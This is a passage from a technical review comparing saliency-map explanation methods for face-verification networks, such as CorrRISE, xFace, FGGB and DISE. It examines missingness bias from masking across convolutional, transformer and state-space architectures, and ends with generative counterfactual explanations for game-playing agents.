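To check their maps, Knoche and Rigoll copied part of one face, such as the eye region or half the face, onto the other. A correct map should then mark the copied part as similar and the rest as dissimilar. The maps did this in all three examples, though least clearly when the copied parts were one eye and the mouth. The test is useful because the correct answer is known, but three examples judged by eye aren't enough to tell how often the method works.

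The size of the patch strongly affected the map, but its shape hardly mattered. Black patches produced the weakest maps, while the maps from grey, white and noise patches differed only slightly.

### CorrRISE

Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi built CorrRISE on RISE, the random-masking method for image classifiers. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) presented an intermediate version, S-RISE, which replaced the class probability with the similarity score. CorrRISE uses a correlation instead.

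The method first draws N random masks, by default 1,000. Each mask is 1 everywhere except in ten randomly placed squares of 30 by 30 pixels, where it is 0. For each mask M_k, the user multiplies photograph A by the mask, which turns the squares black, and records the similarity s_k between the result and the intact photograph B. For every pixel λ, the method then computes the Pearson correlation between the list of scores and the list of mask values at that pixel:

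r(λ) = Σ (s_k − s̄)(M_k(λ) − M̄(λ)) / √[Σ (s_k − s̄)² × Σ (M_k(λ) − M̄(λ))²]

Here s̄ and M̄(λ) are averages over all masks. Pixels with a positive correlation form the map of similar regions, and those with a negative correlation form the map of dissimilar regions. The procedure then runs again with A and B swapped.

An example with four masks and three pixels shows how this differs from RISE:

| Mask | Similarity | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
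|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | visible | visible | hidden |
| 2 | 0.6 | visible | hidden | hidden |
| 3 | 0.4 | hidden | hidden | visible |
| 4 | 0.3 | hidden | visible | visible |
| RISE score | | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| CorrRISE score | | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |

Pixel 2 does not affect the similarity on average, yet RISE gives it a score of 0.50, while CorrRISE gives it 0. Pixel 3 lowers the similarity, and only CorrRISE shows this directly.

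The correlation also removes the problem of different similarity scales, because r would stay the same if every change in the score were half as large. But for the same reason, the map cannot show how strongly a network depends on a region. A network whose score barely changes under masking can produce as vivid a map as one whose score drops sharply.

CorrRISE alters a photograph far more heavily than xFace does. The largest xFace square covers about 6% of the picture. If the CorrRISE squares are equally likely to fall anywhere inside the frame, a mask hides nearly half of the picture on average, and a pixel in the middle of the face is visible in only about a quarter of the masks. xFace therefore measures how much recognition suffers when a small part of an almost complete face is hidden, while CorrRISE measures how well the network recognizes a face from fragments.

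On their main network, Lu and colleagues found that black squares did slightly better than squares dimmed by random amounts, and that 1,000 masks did slightly better than 100. Knoche and Rigoll got faint maps from black squares, but a faint map can still rank the pixels correctly, and the two teams used different methods. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict, and they don't show whether the best fill depends on the network.

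They also replaced all of the network's weights with random numbers, and the maps became meaningless, so the method does not simply highlight the middle of every face. But they judged a few maps by eye and randomised all the layers at once, so the test could not have detected a weak dependence on the last layer, like the one in Noise Sensitivity.

### Gradient-based competitors

Perturbation methods are slow because they need many passes through the network. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) reports that one xFace explanation needs 2,260 passes. Without a graphics card, each explanation took 61 seconds per pair, compared with 0.11 seconds for the verification.

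Gradient methods need fewer passes but require access to the network's internals. Marco Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) (a different Huber from the lead author of the Atari benchmark) proposed one called xSSAB in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*. Once both embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity is just a sum of products, one for each of the n positions in the embedding:

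s = Σ a_k, where a_k = E_A,k × E_B,k

If all n positions contributed equally, each would need to supply 1/n of the threshold for the system to accept the pair. The method counts a product above this value as evidence for a match and one below it as evidence against. Suppose the embeddings have four numbers and the threshold is 0.4, so each position needs to supply 0.1. If the products are 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.05, the similarity is 0.50 and the system accepts the pair. The first two products count for a match and the last two count against it, even though 0.05 is positive. The method maps how each pixel affects each group, then subtracts one map from the other.

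The CorrRISE team developed a gradient method of its own, FGGB, which Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) describe in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*. Gradients can fluctuate sharply or vanish on their way back through a deep network, so the gradient of the final score may miss an important position in the embedding. FGGB therefore computes a separate gradient map G_k for each position, rescales all of them to the same overall size, and only then combines them:

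S = Σ G_k × (a_k − threshold/n)

The FGGB paper calls its method model-agnostic, but the term here means only that the method makes no assumptions about the network's intermediate layers. This stretches the term, because FGGB can't run on a system that returns only a score.

Lu and colleagues compared all four methods on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs from the web. They adapted the deletion and insertion tests by tracking the percentage of pairs that the system judges correctly. They scored maps of similar regions on matching pairs and maps of dissimilar regions on non-matching pairs. A lower score is better for deletion, and a higher score is better for insertion.

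| Method | Needs internals | Similar regions: deletion | Similar regions: insertion | Dissimilar regions: deletion | Dissimilar regions: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFace | no | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| CorrRISE | no | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |
| CorrRISE, modified | no | 23.46 | 87.17 | 63.65 | 93.60 |
| xSSAB | yes | 27.02 | 83.69 | 48.06 | 93.41 |
| FGGB | yes | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |

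On similar regions, the black-box methods did at least as well as the gradient methods. Naively adapting an existing method worked much less well. RISE scored 34.46 on deletion, while Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals, scored 50.00.

On dissimilar regions, the gradient methods did far better on deletion. Lu and colleagues convincingly explain that two different people already have a low similarity score, so covering part of a face can hardly lower it further, and a perturbation method has little change to measure.

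The modified version of CorrRISE takes the parts of face A that the mask would hide and pastes them onto the same places in face B. The resulting picture scores high when compared with B, but the score drops sharply if the pasted part looks unlike B. The method combines this score with the ordinary one, giving the new score more weight the less similar A and B are. The change improved the deletion score from 79.64 to 63.65, which is still well behind the gradient methods. It also gave the best insertion score in the table.

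The deletion scores for dissimilar regions call for caution. The test appears to black out pixels in both photographs, and Lu and colleagues warn that a system can match two unrelated faces when both are masked. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the masking itself rather than from the choice of regions. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense, since it is hard to say which parts of two strangers' faces should count as the most different. They observe that CorrRISE often marks the background as dissimilar, which they consider wrong because the background does not influence the embedding.

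Rankings also depend on the details of the test. In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023), the first paper on CorrRISE, xFace scored 35.21 on deletion and 79.95 on insertion on LFW, behind MinPlus. In a paper a year later, it scored 25.54 and 87.13, ahead of MinPlus. The network had the same design, training loss and accuracy in both papers. The later test blurs each map before ranking its pixels, which may explain part of the improvement. A ten-point gap between two methods can evidently come from something other than the quality of their explanations.

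Ozturk and colleagues ran xFace and xSSAB independently on an ArcFace network and tracked the similarity score itself.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.11 |
| xSSAB | 0.481 | 0.660 | 0.52 |
| xFace | 0.282 | 0.787 | 61 |

The gradient method was over a hundred times faster, but on insertion it did no better than a random map. xFace did much better on average, although its scores on some individual pairs were no better than chance. Ozturk and colleagues argued for a network that explains itself by design, so they had no reason to favour either method.

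Gradient methods can also be slow. Zhang and Günther timed several methods on 700 pairs, running one computation at a time. CorrRISE, a black-box method, took 7,426 seconds. FGGB, a gradient method, took 9,559 seconds because it goes back through the network once for every number in the embedding. They had to write their own version of FGGB, so a better implementation might be faster. Still, the usual contrast between slow black-box methods and fast gradient methods fits xSSAB much more clearly than FGGB.

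### Which networks the developers used

The 2024 CorrRISE paper claims that the method generalises across face-recognition models, and tests it on ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace. These are training losses, the formulas that a network learns to minimise. The 2023 paper states that all three models use the same ResNet-50 feature extractor and training data. The experiment therefore tested the method across different training losses but not across different architectures.

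The FGGB paper does include a different design, MobileFaceNet, which is a small convolutional network for phones. The table shows the results on LFW, with the CorrRISE scores from the 2023 paper.

| Method | Network | Accuracy | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrRISE | ArcFace | 99.53 | 23.29 | 85.70 |
| CorrRISE | MagFace | 99.83 | 23.35 | 85.68 |
| CorrRISE | AdaFace | 99.82 | 23.31 | 85.63 |
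| FGGB | ArcFace | 99.70 | 24.18 | 86.28 |
| FGGB | AdaFace | 99.27 | 21.41 | 83.87 |
| FGGB | MobileFaceNet | 98.87 | 19.32 | 77.73 |

CorrRISE's scores are almost identical on the three networks. The 2024 paper repeats the MagFace and AdaFace figures to the last digit but gives a new ArcFace insertion score, 87.15. By then, the team had switched from 500 masks with random brightness to 1,000 black ones. It apparently reran only ArcFace, so the new gap of about 1.5 points isn't evidence of a difference between the networks.

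Lu and colleagues write that such scores are not directly comparable across models, but then treat their similarity as proof that CorrRISE is model-agnostic. The first claim is safer, and even if the scores were comparable, they would show only that the method still works when the training loss changes.

The FGGB paper draws the same conclusion from its table, where the scores differ much more between networks. From ArcFace to MobileFaceNet, deletion improves by 4.9 points and insertion worsens by 8.6. FGGB has its best deletion score and its worst insertion score on MobileFaceNet. MobileFaceNet is also the least accurate of the three networks, which affects both scores regardless of what the map looks like.

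Marco Huber and colleagues tested xSSAB on four networks with the same ResNet-100 design and training data. Again, only the loss function differs, although the researchers describe the networks as a wide range of diverse models.

In one example from the 2024 CorrRISE paper, ArcFace wrongly accepted a pair of photographs of different people as a match, and AdaFace correctly rejected it. The ArcFace map showed strong similar regions and hardly any dissimilar ones, while the AdaFace map showed strong dissimilar regions. Lu and colleagues take this difference as an explanation of the two decisions. The maps fit the decisions, but the explanation could be tested further, for instance by altering the regions marked as dissimilar in the AdaFace map and checking whether AdaFace then accepts the pair.

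### DISE and the inpainting game

Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, devised a test of explanations with a known answer and ran it on three networks. They begin with two photographs of the same person, called the probe and the mate. A program then repaints one region of the mate, such as the nose, until the network identifies the face as a different person's. The result, called the doppelgänger, differs from the mate only in that region, so an explanation of why the probe matches the mate better than the doppelgänger should highlight that region.

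The test scores a map using a copy of the probe that has the same region repainted and is not given to the explanation method. It replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the copy. If the map is good, the network switches to the doppelgänger's identity, and few of the marked pixels are outside the repainted region. The score is the proportion of cases in which the network switches, at a fixed rate of wrongly marked pixels.

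This avoids the main weakness of ordinary deletion tests, because the replacement pixels form a plausible face instead of leaving black or grey areas. Marco Huber and colleagues later used a similar idea in their Patch-LFW benchmark. They paste 27 small patches from a stranger's face into one photograph of a matching pair and check whether the map highlights the patches whose removal corrects the system's mistake.

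DISE, the perturbation method that Williford and colleagues introduced with the game, extends RISE by concentrating masks on areas that are likely to matter instead of placing them anywhere with equal probability. It finds these areas with excitation backpropagation (EBP), which traces positive contributions back through the network's layers, and ignores the lower half of the resulting map. Each mask blurs two small areas of the face, which worked better than filling them with grey.

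The weight of a mask depends on all three photographs. If p, m and n are the embeddings of the probe, the mate and the doppelgänger, then

g(p) = ‖p − n‖² − ‖p − m‖²

measures how much closer the probe is to the mate. Apart from a margin term, a mask that changes the probe's embedding to p′ gets the weight max(0, g(p) − g(p′)). Masks that remove the mate's advantage therefore count the most.

Williford and colleagues class DISE as a white-box method because EBP needs the network's weights and activations. DISE uses EBP only to choose where to put the masks, and the later steps need only inputs and embeddings. A user with black-box access could use another, open network to find the areas likely to matter. But if the two networks rely on different parts of the face, the masks would miss some of the areas the closed network uses.

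The table shows the results over all regions when 1% or 5% of the other pixels are wrongly marked. Subtree EBP, a second new method from the same paper, combines EBP maps from the internal units that most affect the comparison.

| Network | DISE, 1% | DISE, 5% | Subtree EBP, 1% | Subtree EBP, 5% | EBP, 1% | EBP, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.438 | 0.816 | 0.274 | 0.792 | 0.143 | 0.626 |
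| ResNet-50 | 0.443 | 0.761 | 0.285 | 0.735 | 0.092 | 0.499 |
| LightCNN | 0.202 | 0.587 | 0.250 | 0.643 | 0.027 | 0.307 |

DISE is the best method on both ResNets, but Subtree EBP does better on LightCNN, a shallower convolutional network. Williford and colleagues describe this as a difference between deep and shallow networks. Depth may be the cause, but the networks also have different kinds of layers, and three networks are too few to separate these factors.

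The results for individual regions suggest another explanation, which is that DISE may have failed to transfer because EBP, the part that uses the network's internals, failed to transfer. On LightCNN, DISE beats Subtree EBP for the nose, the eyes and the eyebrows, so it must lose its overall lead on other regions, such as the mouth, the cheeks or the halves of the face. DISE places few masks where EBP assigns little importance, and EBP does very badly on LightCNN. If this explanation is right, plain random masks might have transferred better, although they would have needed more queries.

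Comparisons between rows are also limited because each network had its own set of test cases. Repainting a nose may change how one network identifies a face without changing how another does, so Williford and colleagues kept only the cases that worked for each network. For ResNet-101, 543 of the 3,648 cases remained. The lower scores on LightCNN may partly reflect a harder set. This problem doesn't affect the ranking of methods on a single network.

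### Three depths of one design

Zhang and Günther ran CorrRISE on IResNet18, IResNet50 and IResNet101, three increasingly deep versions of one convolutional design, all trained with the AdaFace loss. They used 30-by-30-pixel squares and 500 masks per pair on every network, so this is a fairly clean test of whether the same settings work at different depths.

Their own method, FAME, competes with CorrRISE. It was first developed to attack face-recognition systems, and uses gradients to change a photograph in up to 500 tiny steps until the similarity drops. The resulting map shows how much each pixel had to change.

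The table gives the results on pairs of frontal photographs from CFP, a collection of faces seen from the front and from the side.

| Method | Deletion, 18 layers | Deletion, 50 | Deletion, 101 | Insertion, 18 layers | Insertion, 50 | Insertion, 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrRISE | 69.19 | 72.68 | 86.46 | 94.43 | 96.27 | 96.81 |
| FAME | 60.75 | 62.20 | 65.70 | 95.58 | 96.00 | 96.71 |
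| FGGB | 62.89 | 64.78 | 69.10 | 88.10 | 88.36 | 91.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 76.94 | 79.11 | 86.41 | 89.02 | 88.60 | 91.94 |

These deletion scores are much higher than those of Lu and colleagues, presumably because Zhang and Günther include non-matching pairs. With both kinds of pairs, guessing gives about 50% accuracy, whereas accuracy on matching pairs alone can fall to zero.

Whether CorrRISE transfers to deeper networks depends on the test. As the network gets deeper, CorrRISE's deletion score worsens by 17 points, while its insertion score improves by more than 2. On IResNet101, it has the best insertion score in the table and the worst deletion score.

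Part of the change in deletion probably comes from the networks. All the methods get worse with depth, including FAME by 5 points and FGGB by 6, so the deeper networks seem less affected by missing pixels. The remaining change of about 11 points is specific to CorrRISE.

Redundancy could explain why the same maps do so well on insertion and so badly on deletion. Suppose a deep network can recognise a frontal face from the eyes alone or from the nose and mouth alone. A map that ranks the eyes highest and the nose and mouth much lower will do very well on insertion, since restoring the eyes is enough for recognition. It will do badly on deletion, because the network can still use the nose and mouth after the eyes are removed. Zhang and Günther found that, on another set of pairs, CorrRISE was slightly better at picking out the most important pixels while FAME was better at finding all the relevant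 ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

The large drop in performance occurs only on the frontal pairs. When one photograph shows the face from the side, CorrRISE's deletion scores at the three depths are 51.94, 55.69 and 56.31, close to FAME's 51.87, 54.84 and 55.82. CorrRISE also shows no such drop on faces with sunglasses or scarves, or on images from surveillance cameras, so it is unlikely to fail on deep networks in general. Because CorrRISE uses random masks and the table gives no margins of error, repeated runs would help show how much of the jump from 72.68 to 86.46 is reliable.

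The study's results for unobstructed faces with neutral expressions are hard to interpret. Every method scored between 50 and 55 on both the deletion and insertion tests at all three depths. Those scores would be excellent for deletion but very poor for insertion, so the cause is more likely to be this part of the test than the maps.

Zhang and Günther had an interest in showing that FAME does better than CorrRISE, and they ran CorrRISE with half as many masks as its 2024 version used. But when Lu and colleagues went from 500 to 1,000 masks, the deletion score improved by only 0.2 points, so the smaller number of masks alone is unlikely to explain the result.

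### Other designs and transformers

Different convolutional designs seem to rely on similar parts of the face. In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) drew gradient-based maps for nine networks from the InceptionResnet, VGG16 and IResNet families. The nose area made up 18.9% to 29.7% of the most relevant regions. They covered the 1% of pixels that the maps ranked highest and found that these positions also mattered to other networks. Covering them lowered the similarity by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random positions.

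This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a closed system, because a map from one network is at least partly valid for another. It also makes it harder to tell whether a method works on a new network. If most networks rely on the middle of the face, a method can produce plausible maps for all of them without showing how they differ.

Transformers would be a harder test because they process images very differently from convolutional networks. Knoche and Rigoll's xFace examples come from FaceTransformer, so a perturbation method can run on a transformer without modification. But they judged those maps by eye and did not compare them with maps from a convolutional network. Ozturk and colleagues included a vision transformer when they compared the accuracy of face-recognition systems, but ran xFace and xSSAB only on a convolutional network. Zhang and Günther leave transformers to future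 work.

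## Why can the same masked image affect two architectures differently?

A black-box method uses only a network's outputs, so architecture can affect the resulting map only through those outputs. If a transformer and a convolutional network gave the same output for every altered image, occlusion would produce the same map for both, and so would LIME and RISE with the same random masks. But nearly all the outputs used to make a map come from images with parts missing. Such images are unlike anything in the training data, so two networks that agree on every natural photograph may still disagree on them.

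In a toy example, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in natural inputs. The function f returns x₁ and the function g returns x₂, so f and g give the same output for every natural input. Blanking x₁ in the input (1, 1) by setting it to 0 changes the output of f from 1 to 0 but leaves the output of g at 1. The table adds two more functions that agree with f and g on every natural input.

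| Function | Drop after blanking x₁ | Drop after blanking x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f: x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| g: x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| the smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |
| the larger of the two | 0 | 0 |

The function f ignores x₂, and its map correctly shows this, so these differences are not errors. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle and failed when it became invisible are a similar real case.

Other differences mean much less. Consider the function

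h(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

On natural inputs the bracket is zero, so h agrees with the other functions for any c. Occlusion gives x₁ an importance of c and x₂ an importance of 1 − c. If c is 5, the importances are 5 and −4, although the output for the natural input is only 1. The training data don't constrain c, so it depends on factors such as the architecture, the random starting weights and the training procedure. The occlusion map correctly describes how h responds to altered inputs but is a poor guide to how h handles natural ones.

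A reasonable rule is to take a difference between two maps seriously if something like the altered inputs could occur in use. People wear sunglasses, so it matters whether a face-recognition network can recognize someone whose eyes are covered. A difference that appears only when ten black squares cover parts of the face matters less, because the network won't meet such images in use.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for avoiding impossible inputs. If data with n features can vary in only d independent directions, the features obey n − d constraints, and splicing values from different sources usually breaks them. The toy example has one constraint, x₁ = x₂. Suppose half the natural inputs are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average output is 0.5 when neither number is known, and knowing either one determines the output. For the input (1, 1), each number then gets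 a Shapley value of 0.25 under both f and g. These values no longer depend on c, but they also hide the fact that f never uses x₂. They show which inputs carry information about the output, whereas people who compare architectures usually want to know what each network does with its inputs, which requires inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ.

### Models that differ only on altered inputs

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as "dog". Blackening the dog in a photograph might then barely lower the "dog" score, so the dog would look unimportant.

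A model's designer can also exploit this. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models whose predictions on real data depend entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background. The designer changes only what the model does with unrealistic inputs, and the Shapley values then give the sensitive feature no importance. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), the same trick misled two scores for evaluating explanations, because they also alter features and measure the change in output. A deletion test would be open to the same attack.

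Gradient methods have a related problem, although they need no masks. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two functions that give the same outputs on all real data. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two other gradient methods each gave an input no importance for one function and some importance for the other. The paper counts this as a failure, which it is if the question is about real data. But the second function does respond to that input outside the real data, just as h does when c is not zero.

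Such disagreement is common in practice. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model on cases where they made identical predictions, and found that SHAP, a tool for estimating Shapley values, and LIME gave them different explanations in more than a third of the cases. In one example, two models both rated a defendant as high-risk. The main factor was prior convictions for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and age for a logistic regression. The two models may well have made the same prediction for different reasons. A method's reliance on black-box access doesn't imply that its explanations should reflect the data and not the architecture, although the paper suggests that they should.

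### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how blanking out parts of an image affects image classifiers. They use "missingness bias" for the distortion that arises when a network treats a blanked region as content rather than as missing. Their main experiments compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They trained both on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 test images.

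Jain and colleagues painted the missing patches black for the ResNet but used token dropping for the transformer. A vision transformer turns each image patch into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so they deleted the tokens of the missing patches and passed on the rest without any fill.

With parts of a picture of a flatworm blacked out, the ResNet's answers were "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer's answers were "flatworm" or "sea slug". The same pattern held over the whole test set:

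- After the random removal of half of each image, the ResNet's predictions piled up on a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly over all classes.
- The ResNet soon changed its predictions even when the least salient patches went first, while the transformer kept most of its predictions after losing large parts of the image.
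- When a prediction did change, the transformer's new label was usually related to the old one. With a quarter of the image gone, the ResNet's new labels had largely lost any connection to the picture.

The ResNet apparently responded to the pattern of black squares, which looks something like a crossword. If losing evidence had been the main cause, removing unimportant patches should have done little harm.

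This comparison changes both the architecture and the way patches are removed. The more important result for model-agnosticism is in an appendix, where the team also blacked out pixels for the transformer. The transformer was more biased than with dropped tokens but still much less biased than the ResNet on all three measures, so the same black squares affected the two networks differently. The convolutional networks ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and VGG-16 behaved much like ResNet-50 when compared with transformers, as did a ResNet trained to resist adversarial attacks.

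Masking can still distort a vision transformer's predictions. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Across their scans, masking generally pushed predictions towards "healthy". They write that nobody yet knows how missingness bias varies with the architecture and the variety of the data together.

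### How a blanked region spreads through a network

The designs of the two architectures suggest reasons for the gap. In a convolutional network, a filter of 3 by 3 pixels centred just outside a black square also covers some black pixels, so its output mixes real content with fill. Each further layer of this kind spreads the mixture one pixel further into the visible part of the image. The square's sharp borders also look like real edges, which early filters detect strongly. In a transformer, a black square aligned with the patches affects only its own tokens at first, and attention can then give those tokens little weight. Jain and colleagues point to this ability to ignore parts of the input, but they didn't test whether it causes the gap. Their two types of network also had different training procedures, apart from the simple crops and flips they shared.

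State-space models are a newer design that reads an image as a sequence. VMamba, for example, scans it in four directions and keeps a running memory h along each scan. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, write the update at step t as

h_t = exp(τ_t A) × h_{t−1} + τ_t B_t u_t

where u_t is the new input, A is fixed, and τ_t and B_t depend on the input. A fill can thus do more than replace the content of a region, because it also changes how much the network remembers of the regions before it. Suppose A is −1 and a black patch raises τ from 0.1 to 1. The network then keeps exp(−1) = 37% of its memory at that step and not exp(−0.1) = 90%, even though the earlier regions are intact.

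Kakati and Puhan did not test perturbation maps. Their method reads the network's internals and explains the difference between its output for an image and its output for a reference image that stands for missing information. The choice of reference plays the same role as a fill, and it changed the maps drastically. Compared with maps that used the average image colour as the reference, maps made with other references had these rank correlations:

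| Reference | Correlation with the average-colour map |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.11 |
| White | 0.22 |
| Blurred image, three strengths | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Random noise | 0.26 |
| Average of four maps with different noise | 0.39 |

The choice of reference even changed conclusions about how the network works. The method assigned 10% of the output difference to the running memory with average colour as the reference, 30% with noise and 56% with blur. The choice therefore matters a great deal for VMamba, but the study includes no convolutional network or transformer, so it does not show whether the choice matters more for VMamba than for other designs.

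### What the bias did to LIME

The bias also affects LIME because LIME relies on predictions for images with many missing regions. Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations with eight fill colours and measured how far the most important patches overlapped for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the overlap was hardly better than for random explanations. For the transformer with dropped tokens, the explanations agreed perfectly, but only because that procedure uses no fill colour, so the agreement is not evidence that the explanations are right.

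They then removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the predicted label changed. They tried four rankings on each network: its own LIME ranking, the LIME ranking from a copy trained from a different random start, the LIME ranking from the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the ResNet, all four changed the label about equally often. On the transformer, its own ranking changed the label most often, followed by the copy's, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect.

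The test blacks out patches of the image, and on the ResNet, blacking out almost any patches soon changes the label. Even a perfect explanation might therefore score little better than a random one, so the test doesn't show that LIME explains transformers well and ResNets no better than chance.

The bias also affects simpler questions, such as whether a classifier needs to see the owner to recognise a dog. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks still found the same objects in the rest of the image. The transformer with dropped tokens was more consistent than the ResNet with black pixels, so someone who used black pixels on the ResNet could easily have overestimated how much it relied on people.

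### The cost of dropping tokens

Token dropping needs no fill, but it requires changing how the network processes an image, so it gives up black-box access. It also has no direct equivalent in a convolutional network, whose filters need a complete grid of pixels. A method that drops tokens in one architecture and fills in masked pixels in the other is therefore not the same method on both.

Smaller problems remain for transformers. If a region does not line up with the patches, Jain and colleagues drop every token it touches, which removes slightly more than intended. The network was also trained only on complete images, so an incomplete set of tokens is a new kind of input. Dropping tokens worked well on ImageNet, but Sridhar and colleagues found that built-in support for missing data does not always help. XGBoost can handle missing values natively, yet on two medical datasets this led to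 worse bias than replacing them with averages.

### Training on masked inputs

Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half the patches missing from each training image. The ResNet became much more stable when patches were missing, while the transformer with dropped tokens changed little. Retraining also fixed the LIME test on the ResNet, where the four rankings now gave different results and the network's own explanation did best.

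The drawback of retraining is that the explanation then concerns a different network. In the toy example, f reads only x₁. Retraining it to give the original answer when one number is missing would reward an output of 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0). That pushes f towards returning the larger of the two numbers. This new function can use either input, and its occlusion map is zero everywhere. The new map is wrong for f, even if it is right for the new function. Retraining also requires the training data and the right to modify the model, and took around 20 hours on four graphics processors for a network of this size.

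Training can make a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model: one they had fine-tuned to classify texts, and the publicly available version trained to follow instructions. In movie-review sentences, they altered the 10% to 50% of words that an explanation method ranked highest. They counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences.

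| Alteration | Abnormal for the fine-tuned model | Abnormal for the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the words | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replacing them with an "unknown word" marker | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Replacing them with a mask marker | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocking attention to them | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Having another language model write new words | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

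The ranges cover three explanation methods. Blocking attention is the closest equivalent to dropping tokens, but it still made most sentences abnormal for the instruction-tuned model.

The low figures for the fine-tuned model don't prove that it handles gaps well, because fine-tuning may have made it worse at noticing odd text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh suggest. But a second result is also evidence that it does. When they ranked explanation methods by how few words had to change to flip the prediction, the ranking for the fine-tuned model was similar for all kinds of alteration. For the instruction-tuned model, the ranking was consistent only when other language models wrote the new words. Someone who found such a difference between two models with different designs might easily attribute it to the architecture.

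### Blur, several fills and generated content

Blurring needs no extra access and reduces the bias. But in Jain and colleagues' tests, the ResNet remained biased with blur, and people could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred picture. Part of the improvement may therefore come from removing less information. The same blur will also remove less information for a network that works well on blurred images than for one that doesn't.

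Using several fills also preserves black-box access, though it takes more queries. It can expose results that depend on one colour, like the reversals between black and grey on Atari games, but it can't remove an error that all the fills share. Jain and colleagues found much the same bias in the ResNet whether they used black, the average colour, or a random colour for each image or each pixel, so averaging the maps from these four fills would not remove the bias.

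A more ambitious approach is to fill the masked region with realistic content from a generative model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls keeping perturbations realistic the principled solution, because a network extrapolates when its input is unrealistic. It also notes that this requires a second model, whose own validity needs checking.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) is a method of this kind for game agents. It generates a new version of a game frame, meant to make the agent choose a different action. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the agent avoids the shortest route to a pill. In the generated frame, the ghost is gone and the agent takes that route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

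The generator needs only frames labelled with the action the agent chose. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict each frame's action. The generator learns to produce frames that the discriminator classifies as real and assigns to the requested action. It is also trained so that changing a frame to another action and back restores the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

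*Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) includes a table of how often the agent chose the requested action. The earlier method needed extensive access to the agent's internals.

| Agent | Algorithm | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal reward | DQN | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, reward only for power pills | DQN | 49% | 20% |
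| Pac-Man, reward for avoiding ghosts | ACER | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | A3C | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own cannon | A3C | 53% | 17% |

The black-box method did better throughout, and its results are far above chance, given five or six possible actions. In the example frames, it moved the cannon for the normal agent and correctly left it unchanged for the agent that could not see it. Huber calls the method fully model-agnostic and cites the three training algorithms as proof. The claim holds for access to the agent but less well for fidelity, since the method failed in 30% to 54% of cases. One reason may be that the generator learns from the discriminator's prediction of the action, and training never checks that prediction against what the agent does on the generated frames.

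The method also needs a new generator for each agent, and its success depends on how the training data are prepared. For the first Pac-Man agent, success fell from 59% to 45% when Huber trained the generator without removing duplicate frames and balancing the actions. The resulting inputs are also not entirely natural. The agents normally receive the last four frames, but the method generates only one, which Huber repeats four times, so the agent receives a realistic scene in which nothing moves.

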